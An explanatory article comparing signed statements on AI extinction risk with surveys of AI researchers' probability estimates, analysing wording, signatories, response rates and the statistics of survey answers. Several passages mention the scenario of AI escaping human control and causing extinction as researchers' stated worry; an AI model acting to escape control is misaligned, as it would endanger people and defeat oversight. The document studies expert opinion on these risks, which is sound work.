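# AI risk consensus statements compared with surveys of AI researchers' extinction estimates

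## Two kinds of evidence about what AI researchers believe

Hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures have signed statements about the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, and thousands of AI researchers have answered questionnaires that touch on the same danger. People cite both when arguing over the claim that "AI experts agree that AI poses a risk of extinction". A count alone does not settle that claim, because the statements and questionnaires record different things about groups of people that only partly overlap.

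To produce a signed statement, an organisation writes a text, invites people to endorse it and publishes the names of those who do. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, or "extinction statement", which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, published in May 2023. It calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the signers as a "historic coalition of AI experts", and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported the statement as a new warning from scientists and tech industry leaders. It is easy to move from these descriptions to the claim that "AI experts agree".

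Survey organisers draw up a list of researchers, write to them, and count every reply, including those from people who find the question silly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the "2023 survey of AI authors", reports that the median answer among 2,778 respondents for the chance of an extinction-scale catastrophe was 5 percent. By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", because only about 3 percent of respondents to a University College London (UCL) survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

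### Why signatures and survey answers might match, and why they might not

There are decent reasons to expect the signatures and the survey estimates to match. The signers and respondents work largely in the same field, and they wrote about the same danger within months of one another. Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks and Xianyuan Zhan are on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories and also among the participants whom Grace and colleagues thank by name. A researcher who was honest in both the statement and the survey should give an extinction estimate consistent with having signed.

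Survey respondents give a probability of extinction, but people who sign a consensus statement only agree to a sentence, which is compatible with many different probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent may sign gladly because they find even that chance of losing everyone intolerable. Dislike of the comparison with nuclear war, or distrust of the company executives on the list, may perhaps lead someone who puts it at 20 percent to refuse. Inferring a probability from a signature requires an assumption about how large a risk must be before it deserves priority, and signers may not share that assumption.

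Recruitment is a separate problem from wording, since a survey can use the same sentence that signatories endorsed. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) did so, and around 40 percent of the students agreed with it. Students are not AI researchers, so the result is little evidence of expert opinion, but it does give the share of respondents who agreed. A list of signatories can't provide such a share, because a researcher whose name is missing may have disagreed, may never have seen the text, or may sign nothing on principle. The Center for AI Safety did not set out to measure a share. Its preamble gives the aim as "common knowledge" of the growing number of people who take the most severe risks seriously, and a list of names can serve that aim however many others don't sign.

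The danger itself also differs a little between the two. Signers of the extinction statement endorsed a sentence about extinction. The most direct questions in the 2023 survey of AI authors concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The term "extinction-level outcome" covers both halves of that phrase. It therefore includes a future in which billions of people are alive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them. Since extinction is only one of the ways for such an outcome to come about,

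$$P(\text{extinction}) \le P(\text{extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment}).$$

A respondent who answers 5 percent might put the chance of extinction alone at 5 percent or at 1 percent. The survey figures are an upper limit on respondents' estimates of literal extinction, and it is unknown how much lower those estimates are, if at all.

### The dates

- 3 May to 28 June 2016: Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences. They received 352 responses.
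- 12 June to 3 August 2022: researchers at AI Impacts, a group based in Berkeley, California, repeated the survey with almost the same questions and received 738 responses, as described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).
- 22 March 2023: the pause letter appeared. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
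- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement.
- 11 to 24 October 2023: AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI authors, nearly five months after the extinction statement.
- 20 June to 22 July 2024: the UCL team collected its answers.
- October 2025: Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the 2023 survey in a journal. On the 22nd, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the superintelligence statement, whose signers want a prohibition on AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
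- March 2026: O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed the UCL answers.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a warning on the 8th that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill, in the words that Forlini (2026) quotes. Two current Anthropic employees confirmed some of Coxon's assertions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's leaders had issued warnings of their own days before, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, noted.

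The 5 percent figure predates all of the letters, so they cannot have caused it. AI Impacts found it in 2022, and Grace and colleagues found it in 2016 for an outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The letters may still have influenced the October 2023 answers, which came after months of publicity about them.

Publication dates can also make survey data look newer than it is. The journal article of October 2025 reports answers from 2023, and the UCL paper of March 2026 reports answers from 2024. The staff warnings of September 2026 are much more recent, but they are neither a signed text nor a survey. Coxon was well placed to describe what colleagues believe, but nobody counted how many of them believe it.

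### Nine invented answers

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and a credence in AI catastrophe is called a "p(doom)" in the field's slang. Someone with a 5 percent credence in an extinction-level outcome expects it not to happen. Whether they also think that AI "poses a risk" depends on how small a chance they count as a risk, and people use the word for anything from one in a thousand to one in two. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a survey to investigate why prominent researchers' views of the danger differ so widely.

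Suppose nine researchers give these credences, in percent, from lowest to highest:

$$0,\quad 0,\quad 1,\quad 3,\quad 5,\quad 10,\quad 20,\quad 25,\quad 80$$

The median is the middle answer in the ordered list, here the fifth, which is 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, 144 / 9 = 16 percent. The interquartile range measures spread as the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. With nine answers, these are the third and the seventh, so the range is 20 − 1 = 19 percentage points. These numbers are made up, but they resemble the real ones. For their main question about an extinction-level outcome, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5 percent, a mean of 16.2 percent and an interquartile range of 19 points.

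Why is the mean three times the median? Measure each answer by its distance from 5:

$$\text{mean} = 5 + \frac{-5-5-4-2+0+5+15+20+75}{9} = 5 + \frac{99}{9} = 16$$

The four low answers are a combined 16 points below the median, and the four high ones are a combined 115 points above it, which pulls the mean above the median. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so an answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5 percent but up to 95 points above it. The respondent who answered 80 percent accounts for 75 of the 115 points. If that respondent had answered 26 percent instead, the mean would drop to 10 percent, but the median and the interquartile range would not change.

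Neither the median nor the mean is the single correct average. The median is the middle respondent's estimate. The mean is the probability one would reach by picking a respondent at random and trusting that person's estimate, so it gives the very worried their full weight. A median of 5 percent does not imply that most respondents gave an answer near 5 percent. Only one of the nine did, while two saw no chance at all and four (44 percent) saw a chance of at least 10 percent. Someone could therefore make the group sound either calm or alarmed using only accurate figures.

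A larger survey would not shrink this disagreement. Ninety respondents with the same mix of views would have roughly the same interquartile range as the nine, although their mean would estimate the field's mean more precisely. Grace and colleagues note that the band around their respondents' average forecast of when advanced AI will arrive was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because predictions had converged.

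### Who gets the questions and who replies

How well the respondents represent AI researchers in general depends first on the sampling frame, the list of people from which a survey draws its respondents. The profession has no membership roll, so survey teams have built their own lists. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues took everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading conferences and journals. That frame includes a doctoral student with one paper at those conferences but not a company researcher who published nothing that year, however much that person knows about the newest systems. O'Donovan and colleagues built a broader list from people with papers in AI-related categories of a preprint repository, which brought in scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

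The response rate is the share of people contacted who reply. For the 2023 survey of AI authors it was 15 percent, or 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses. Organisers count responses differently, so rates from different surveys may not be comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent, which corresponds to the 7,595 questionnaires that people started, out of 99,516 invitations. Counting only the 5,318 that people finished would give 5.3 percent.

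Non-response bias occurs when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't, and a low response rate is harmful only if this happens. Suppose the nine researchers above were the only ones to reply out of sixty, which is also 15 percent. If the other fifty-one were just busy, the nine are a small but fair sample. If the fifty-one ignored the invitation because they think talk of extinction is nonsense, and would all have answered 0, the median for the sixty is 0. If they would all have answered 20, the median is 20. The nine replies are the same in each case, so a reader can't tell from them which case is true.

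At least one researcher, Thomas Dietterich, is known to have refused for such a reason. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part, objecting that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One refusal would not change the survey's medians, but they could be biased if many others also declined without saying so publicly, or if the most alarmed researchers were the most eager to reply.

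Survey organisers can test only indirectly whether respondents and non-respondents hold different views. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues left the subject out of the invitation, then looked up public information on 399 researchers who had not responded and compared them with those who had. The two groups differed little in citation counts, seniority, gender and country of origin. That is somewhat reassuring, but they could still have differed in their opinions about AI, which nobody can look up for people who never answered.

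### The order of the check

Testing the claim that AI experts agree takes eight steps, and the later ones lean on the earlier:

1. Establish what the signers of the statements assented to, and who they are.
2. Set out what the 2023 survey of AI authors asked and what came back.
3. Work out how far non-response, and the way the organisers put their questions, could have moved those figures.
4. Bring in the surveys that asked about worries and priorities instead of probabilities.
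5. See how the answer changes with the kind of expert and with the year.
6. Derive what the extinction statement implies about a signer's credence, and hold that against the survey figures.
7. Correct the common misquotations, and find a wording that reports the comparison fairly.
8. Decide how far the statements and the surveys agree.

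## What a signed statement asserts and whom it counts

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence. People tend to remember it as "experts think AI might kill everyone," which is stronger than the wording.

The sentence opens with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which means reducing the risk but does not specify how. The signers did not endorse a law, a pause, a treaty or a research programme, and some of them want opposite things. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who two months earlier had called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest models. The wording presupposes that some risk exists, but not how large it is or how AI would cause extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, people turning very powerful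 AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, and someone who believes in only one of them can sign.

The statement also gives no date, so a signer may expect the danger in five years or in a hundred. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Bruce Schneier approvingly quotes Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who guess that most signers think runaway AI is still some way off and would require a significant scientific advance.

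The phrase "should be a global priority" expresses a judgement about what the world ought to do. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about this, for instance because one thinks the harms AI already causes deserve attention first. The wording "a global priority" also does not imply that this priority outranks any other.

The sentence ends with "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Read strictly, this compares how much attention the dangers deserve and leaves open how likely or how bad they are. Schneier, who writes about computer security and lectures at Harvard Kennedy School, signed the statement but read it differently. Two days after its release he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had thought the sentence grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as something to take seriously without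 panicking, and he admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction". His name was still on the list in October 2024.

The statement calls for making AI extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is easily mistaken for a claim that the risks are similar in size. Governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war mainly because these could kill millions, and few people expect either to kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety itself blurred this distinction when it headed its press release with a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares size. The 2023 signers put their names to the text under a milder title, "Statement on AI Risk", which the centre still used in January 2026. By November 2026, the page was titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

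### Why the sentence is so short

The centre explained its reasons in a preamble, which was more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. It wrote that people find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". It also aimed to create common knowledge, which in the technical sense means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher might worry about extinction in private and keep quiet for fear of looking like a crank. It would help a little to learn that Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern neural networks, also worries, but it would help more to learn that all of one's colleagues have seen his name on a public list, because the subject is then safe to raise with them.

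A statement meant to attract many signatures should be vague rather than precise, since every added probability, date or remedy would put off some signers. Vagueness is reasonable if the goal is to start a conversation, but it makes it harder to tell later what the signers think.

The names already on a statement also influence who signs it next. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an "information cascade", in which people who see that many others have endorsed a belief copy the group instead of using their own judgement. The article is about the 100 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, but the point also applies to signatures. If a professor signs because Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did, the professor's name adds less independent evidence than theirs. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so this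 is no reason to think the signers are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat several hundred names as several hundred separate assessments.

Public statements may also understate private worry. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. This is one former employee's account and is hard to check. If it is right, some people who would endorse a much stronger statement have signed only mild ones.

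### Which credences fit a signature

How likely must a person think extinction is before the sentence seems true to them? One way to answer is to compare expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. With about 8 billion people alive, someone whose credence in extinction from AI is 0.1 percent should expect

$$0.001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000{,}000$$

deaths on average. Suppose this person also thinks that a pandemic with a one-in-ten chance of killing 80 million people would deserve to be a global priority. The expected toll of that pandemic is 8 million too, so consistency would push them towards signing. Someone at 50 percent, with an expected toll of 4 billion, could sign the same sentence.

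More generally, let $T$ be the expected toll at which a person thinks a danger deserves global priority, and $N$ the number of people alive. On this way of reasoning, the person can sign whenever their credence $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{T}{N}.$$

The threshold is 0.0125 percent if $T$ is 1 million and 1.25 percent if $T$ is 100 million. Even a demanding signer could therefore have any credence from about 1 percent to certainty.

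This arithmetic assumes that signers weigh dangers by expected value, but they may not. Some people disregard very small probabilities, so they would need a higher estimate before signing. Others count the generations who would never be born, so a far lower estimate would be enough. Priority also depends on whether effort would help. A person who puts extinction at 50 percent but believes nothing can prevent it has little reason to call for mitigation. The arithmetic shows that a low credence is enough to make signing reasonable, but not how any particular signer reached that decision.

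### What signers and non-signers have estimated

Some of the people on the list have published numbers, so the range can be illustrated with real estimates. Several of these estimates circulated again in September 2026, when Coxon's post set off a public argument. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that AI researchers backed the warning while the Pentagon rejected it. Scribner and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected estimates from well-known figures that week. The table includes these estimates and Schneier's remark, and adds two prominent people who are not on the list.

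| Person | On the list? | Estimate | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Schneier | Yes | AI does not pose a risk of extinction | June 2023 | Schneier |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | 10 to 20 percent | August 2026 | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Yes | Over 10 percent for extinction within a decade | September 2026 | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Yes | 25 percent that things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Axios |
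| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | Yes | 99.99 percent | Reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | No | About 20 percent | Reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Reported September 2026 | Scribner |

The five signers all endorsed the same 22-word statement, although their estimates of the risk of extinction range from zero to near certainty.

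The figures are not strictly comparable. Hubinger's is for literal extinction within ten years. Amodei's is for a very bad outcome, which could leave most people alive, and Scribner gives it as a range of 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Axios describes Hinton's figure as a chance of extinction, but Scribner lists it under p(doom). Some people use that term for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton does not put much weight on the number, and told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

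Only Schneier's comment dates from the week of the signing. The others gave or repeated their estimates two or three years later, after AI had become far more capable, so their numbers are weak evidence of what they thought in May 2023. Paul Christiano, a signer who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, appears to have grown more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. This serious warning is conditional and includes no number. A 2023 signature doesn't show whether a signer's views have changed since.

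The five people in the table are a tiny part of the list of signers. Signers who state a probability publicly are likely to be more interested in the question, and perhaps more alarmed, than those who don't. The table shows that signers' estimates can be very far apart, but averaging them would be a mistake.

Musk and LeCun did not sign the extinction statement. Hinton did, and Musk's estimate is at the top of Hinton's range. LeCun, who thinks any such number is a wild guess, is much less worried than either. But by the arithmetic above, even LeCun's comparison does not rule out signing. If someone put a nuclear holocaust at 2 percent and AI extinction at a tenth of that, the expected toll from AI would still be 16 million people. LeCun probably differs from the signers on more than the probability. He may also disagree with them about which dangers deserve public attention and whether talk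 of extinction does any good.

### Statements that ask for action

Unlike the extinction statement, the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025 include demands. Readers can therefore learn more from a signature about which policies the signer supports, but no more about how likely the signer thinks extinction is.

The pause letter had over 1,100 signers at its release, including Musk, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. It was much longer than the extinction statement, and it called for a six-month moratorium and gave several reasons for one. A person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, or refuse because six months seemed pointless.

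The superintelligence statement makes "broad scientific consensus" on safety a condition for lifting its proposed ban. The signers therefore imply that scientists do not yet agree superintelligence is safe. The phrase is easy to misuse as evidence that scientists agree it is dangerous, which the signers do not claim. If half of all researchers thought superintelligence safe and half thought it deadly, the condition would be unmet.

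The demand is still a strong one. A signer writing in Asia Times called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. The context paragraph in the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists concerns about economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost control and national security before "even potential human extinction", so a signer might care mainly about jobs or civil liberties. Hinton and Bengio both signed, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported. Their signatures are evidence that they oppose a rush to superintelligence, but learning how likely they think extinction is would take a separate question.

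### Why people signed the pause letter

Few people have asked signers directly what they meant. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) did so for the pause letter in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 people, mainly the first hundred signers with public email addresses and early signers connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers, asking why each had signed and what worried them about AI.

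Almost none had signed with much hope that a six-month pause would happen. Several wanted to give companies an excuse to slow down, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have a public impact. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described weighing up the document and finding that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe", which Struckman and Kupiec took to be the common attitude.

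A large majority of those who took part did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. They spoke instead about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher who worried most about existential risk. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue powerful AI, which shows that a strong policy view can rest on a low probability.

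The study is small, and its participants chose to take part. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "unabashed sampling bias", so their proportions should not be generalized to the tens of thousands who signed the pause letter. But the interviews include a few clear counterexamples, which are enough to refute the assumption that everyone who signs a warning believes its most dramatic line.

The finding applies only in part to the extinction statement. Vardi, Rosman, Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola and Alessandro Saffiotti all took part in the study, and all five also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Vardi had told the interviewers that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that people must deal with the "clear and present danger". But someone who dislikes most of a long letter can sign it for the parts they like, whereas a sentence on one subject leaves less to choose from. It would be surprising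 if most of the statement's signers had overlooked the word "extinction" as Schneier did. Some seem to have had a wider set of harms in mind, though. Scott Niekum, a signer who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, spoke on the radio of threats ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe (Michigan Public, 2023).

### Who is on the list

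Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety released it. His description of them as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI was too narrow. A day later, the list included the climate writer Bill McKibben, the musician Grimes, a former president of Estonia and many physicists and philosophers.

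By October 2024 the list had grown to about 690 names. The Center for AI Safety labels about 310 of them, fewer than half, "AI Scientists" and nearly all the rest "Other Notable Figures". The sorting is rough, since a director of marketing science at Meta is labelled an AI scientist but the chair of computer science at Stanford is not. Of the three Turing Award winners featured in the centre's press release, Hinton and Bengio are listed as AI scientists and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, as a notable figure.

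The list is still impressive. It includes Hinton and Bengio, whom the centre called the two most cited computer scientists, the people who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, also signed. The centre noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, although at least two Meta employees later appeared on the list. More than 60 signers, close to a tenth of the total, give Google DeepMind as an employer. Signatures naturally cluster like this because people pass a text on to colleagues, so the list partly reflects who knows whom.

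The centre verified signers by email confirmation or personal contact, and people who sign through the website must answer a verification email. These checks guard against forged names but do not test whether a signer knows much about AI or understood the sentence the same way other signers did.

Statements with more signatures have usually been opened to more kinds of people. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement on the day of its release, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total above 50,000. The signatories are mostly members of the public. Signatures from 310 scientists are more relevant to what AI researchers believe than signatures from 50,000 people of unknown background.

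### The missing denominator

The percentage of people who signed cannot be calculated without knowing how many had the chance to sign. Nobody outside the centre knows whom it approached, how many of them declined, or how many researchers found the text on their own and ignored it.

One could substitute the size of the whole field, but the result is almost empty. Let $N$ be the number of AI researchers, $S$ the number who signed and $D$ the number who have publicly disagreed. If everyone who signed agrees with the sentence, then

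$$\frac{S}{N} \le \text{share who agree} \le 1 - \frac{D}{N}.$$

If $N$ is the 18,459 researchers whom the organisers of the 2023 survey could reach by email, and we pretend that all 310 AI scientists on the list are among them, the lower limit on the share who agree is 310 / 18,459, or 1.7 percent. With a thousand public dissenters, the upper limit would be about 95 percent. The true share could be anywhere in between. Critics who say "only 1.7 percent of AI researchers signed" and enthusiasts who say "AI researchers agree" both make the error of treating silence as an answer.

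Even the prominent people who did not sign differ in their views. LeCun disagrees with the signers, or comes close to it, while Musk's absence cannot be due to a lack of concern. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who also did not sign, was sceptical of the extinction argument but committed to talking to people who accept it, to make sure he understood it.

Opponents have also collected signatures. In July 2023 BCS, a British professional body for computing, published an open letter whose signers rejected the doomsday predictions of Musk and Altman (Fortune, 2023). Adding more names to either side's list would not show how the field divides, because each list includes only people who already agree with it.

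A letter from a well-defined group gives somewhat better evidence of how widely its members share a view. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The companies know how many people they employ, so the share of staff who signed could be calculated. That share would be a minimum for support, because some employees who agree will not want to sign a letter about their employer's business. It would measure support for pacing, which people may favour for reasons other than extinction.

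Climate science shows how badly a long list of signers can misrepresent a field's opinion, because surveys have measured that opinion separately. In 1998 and again in 2007, Arthur Robinson of the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine circulated the Oregon Petition, which urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and disputed the scientific consensus on warming. In 2008 Robinson put the total at more than 31,000 signers, 9,000 of them with doctorates. Critics questioned whether the signers were genuine and what they knew about climate. Even if every name was real, 31,000 signers would be only 0.3 percent of Americans with a suitable science degree, assuming for illustration that there were ten million of them. Surveys have found that more than nine in ten actively publishing climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet.

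The extinction statement is a far better list than Robinson's Oregon Petition. The centre checked identities, and many signers are leading figures in the field, so the statement shows that concern about extinction is respectable among top AI researchers. The petition could not show even that doubts about warming were respectable among top climate scientists. Its length also did not indicate what climate scientists believed, which people learned by surveying scientists who had not volunteered an opinion.

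## What the 2023 survey of AI authors asked and found

For the 2023 survey of AI authors, AI Impacts contacted everyone in a defined group whose address it could find, including people who had never spoken publicly about extinction. The researchers on the Center for AI Safety's list, by contrast, volunteered to be on it.

### How the organisers ran the survey

The survey targeted researchers who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 did not work, and the 15 percent response rate is based on the remaining 18,459. The organisers counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, which excluded 492 people who opened the questionnaire but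 answered nothing.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers first ran a trial with two random groups of 1,003 addresses, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everybody, including the unpaid group. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's opinions about risk would be less likely to affect whether they took part.

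No respondent saw every question. To cover more topics in a questionnaire of about 16 minutes, the organisers showed most questions to a random portion of respondents, between 5 and 50 percent of them according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One of the questions about extinction therefore has only 655 answers from the 2,778 respondents. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, so few of the other 2,123 are likely to have declined to answer it. Because the people shown each question were chosen at random, the 655 answers are a fair sample of what all the respondents would have said, and a percentage calculated from them should usually be within about 4 points of the figure for the whole group. Random assignment does not, however, make the respondents resemble the people who ignored the invitation.

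### Four questions about catastrophe

The survey asked every respondent about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good", such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The software did not let anyone skip this question.

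Near the end of the questionnaire, each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about some cause bringing about an extinction-level outcome, which includes permanent and severe disempowerment. They differed in the cause and the time limit:

- The general question went to about half of the respondents. It gave the cause as "future AI advances" and set no time limit.
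- The loss-of-control question went to about a quarter. It gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question went to the remaining quarter. It repeated the general question and added "within the next 100 years".

These differences in wording change what a respondent has to estimate. The "extremely bad" question asks respondents to assume that machines will someday outperform people at everything. The direct questions don't, so someone who doubts that such machines will ever exist has a reason to give them a lower number. "Extremely bad" is also broader, since extinction is only an example. A respondent could have counted a collapse of civilisation from which humanity eventually recovers, which would not count under the direct questions.

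The loss-of-control question leaves out catastrophes in which an AI does what its user wants, such as helping a terrorist design a virus. The 100-year question leaves out everything after 2123, though that may not exclude much, because the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047.

### The figures

The table gives the results for all four questions. The numbers of respondents come from the journal article, the means and medians from AI Impacts, and the measures of spread from Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint. Two cells are empty because AI Impacts lists only a mean and a median for the "extremely bad" question.

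| Question | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 9% | – | 5% | – |
| General: extinction-level outcome from future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Loss of control: the same through human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |
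| 100-year: the same as the general question, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 19.9 points |

Of the respondents, 97 percent answered the "extremely bad" question and 95 percent answered one of the direct questions. The familiar figure of 5 percent was the median answer to three of the four questions.

The standard deviation, a second measure of spread, is roughly the typical distance between an answer and the mean, with large distances counting for more. For the general question it was 23 points, which is closer to the maximum possible with a mean of 16.2 percent (about 37 points) than to zero. It would have been zero if every respondent had answered 16.2 percent, and it would have reached the maximum if 16.2 percent of respondents had answered 100 percent and the rest 0.

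### What a median of 5 and a range of 19 look like

The published figures for the general question are enough to reconstruct roughly how the answers fell. Let $q_{25}$ be the answer a quarter of the way up the ordered list and $q_{75}$ the answer three quarters of the way up. The lower one must lie between zero and the median, and the upper one is 19 points above it:

$$0 \le q_{25} \le 5, \qquad q_{75} = q_{25} + 19, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 19 \le q_{75} \le 24.$$

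People tend to give round numbers, so the quartiles are most likely 1 and 20 percent. If so, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. About one in eight random pairs of respondents would then include one person from each group, with estimates that differ at least twentyfold.

The mean makes it possible to say more about the most worried quarter. Suppose that everyone else gave the highest answer that their place in the list allows. The lowest quarter would all have answered 1, the next quarter 5 and the third quarter 20. Those three groups would still pull the overall mean down so far that the top quarter must have given much larger numbers to bring it up to 16.2:

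$$\text{average of the top quarter} \ge 4 \times 16.2 - (1 + 5 + 20) = 38.8 \text{ percent}.$$

If the quartiles were 5 and 24 instead of 1 and 20, the same calculation would give at least 30.8 percent. About a quarter of the respondents saw almost no risk, and about a quarter gave estimates that averaged somewhere above 30 percent, so the survey did not find broad agreement in the field on a risk of around 5 percent.

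Answers to the loss-of-control question varied even more. By the same reasoning, their upper quartile lies between 29 and 39 percent, so a quarter of the people asked gave a probability of about 30 percent or more.

### How many respondents were above each threshold

On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 5 percent, 38 percent gave at least 10 percent, and one in ten gave at least 25 percent. The share giving at least 10 percent was higher on the direct questions, at 47 percent for the general question, 51 percent for the one on loss of control, and 41 percent for the 100-year version.

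The paper describes these last three figures inconsistently. In one passage Grace and colleagues call them the shares who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, but in the abstract they write "at least". The abstract must be right. If 51 percent of the people who got the loss-of-control question had answered above 10 percent, the median would also be above 10 percent, but it is exactly 10. The difference matters because many people choose round numbers like 10.

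The earlier surveys give more detail about the extremes of the distribution. AI Impacts reported that a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of zero. Probably almost three quarters gave at least 1 percent, since few people write fractions of a percent. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), 9 percent of respondents in 2022 thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not, up from 3 percent in 2016.

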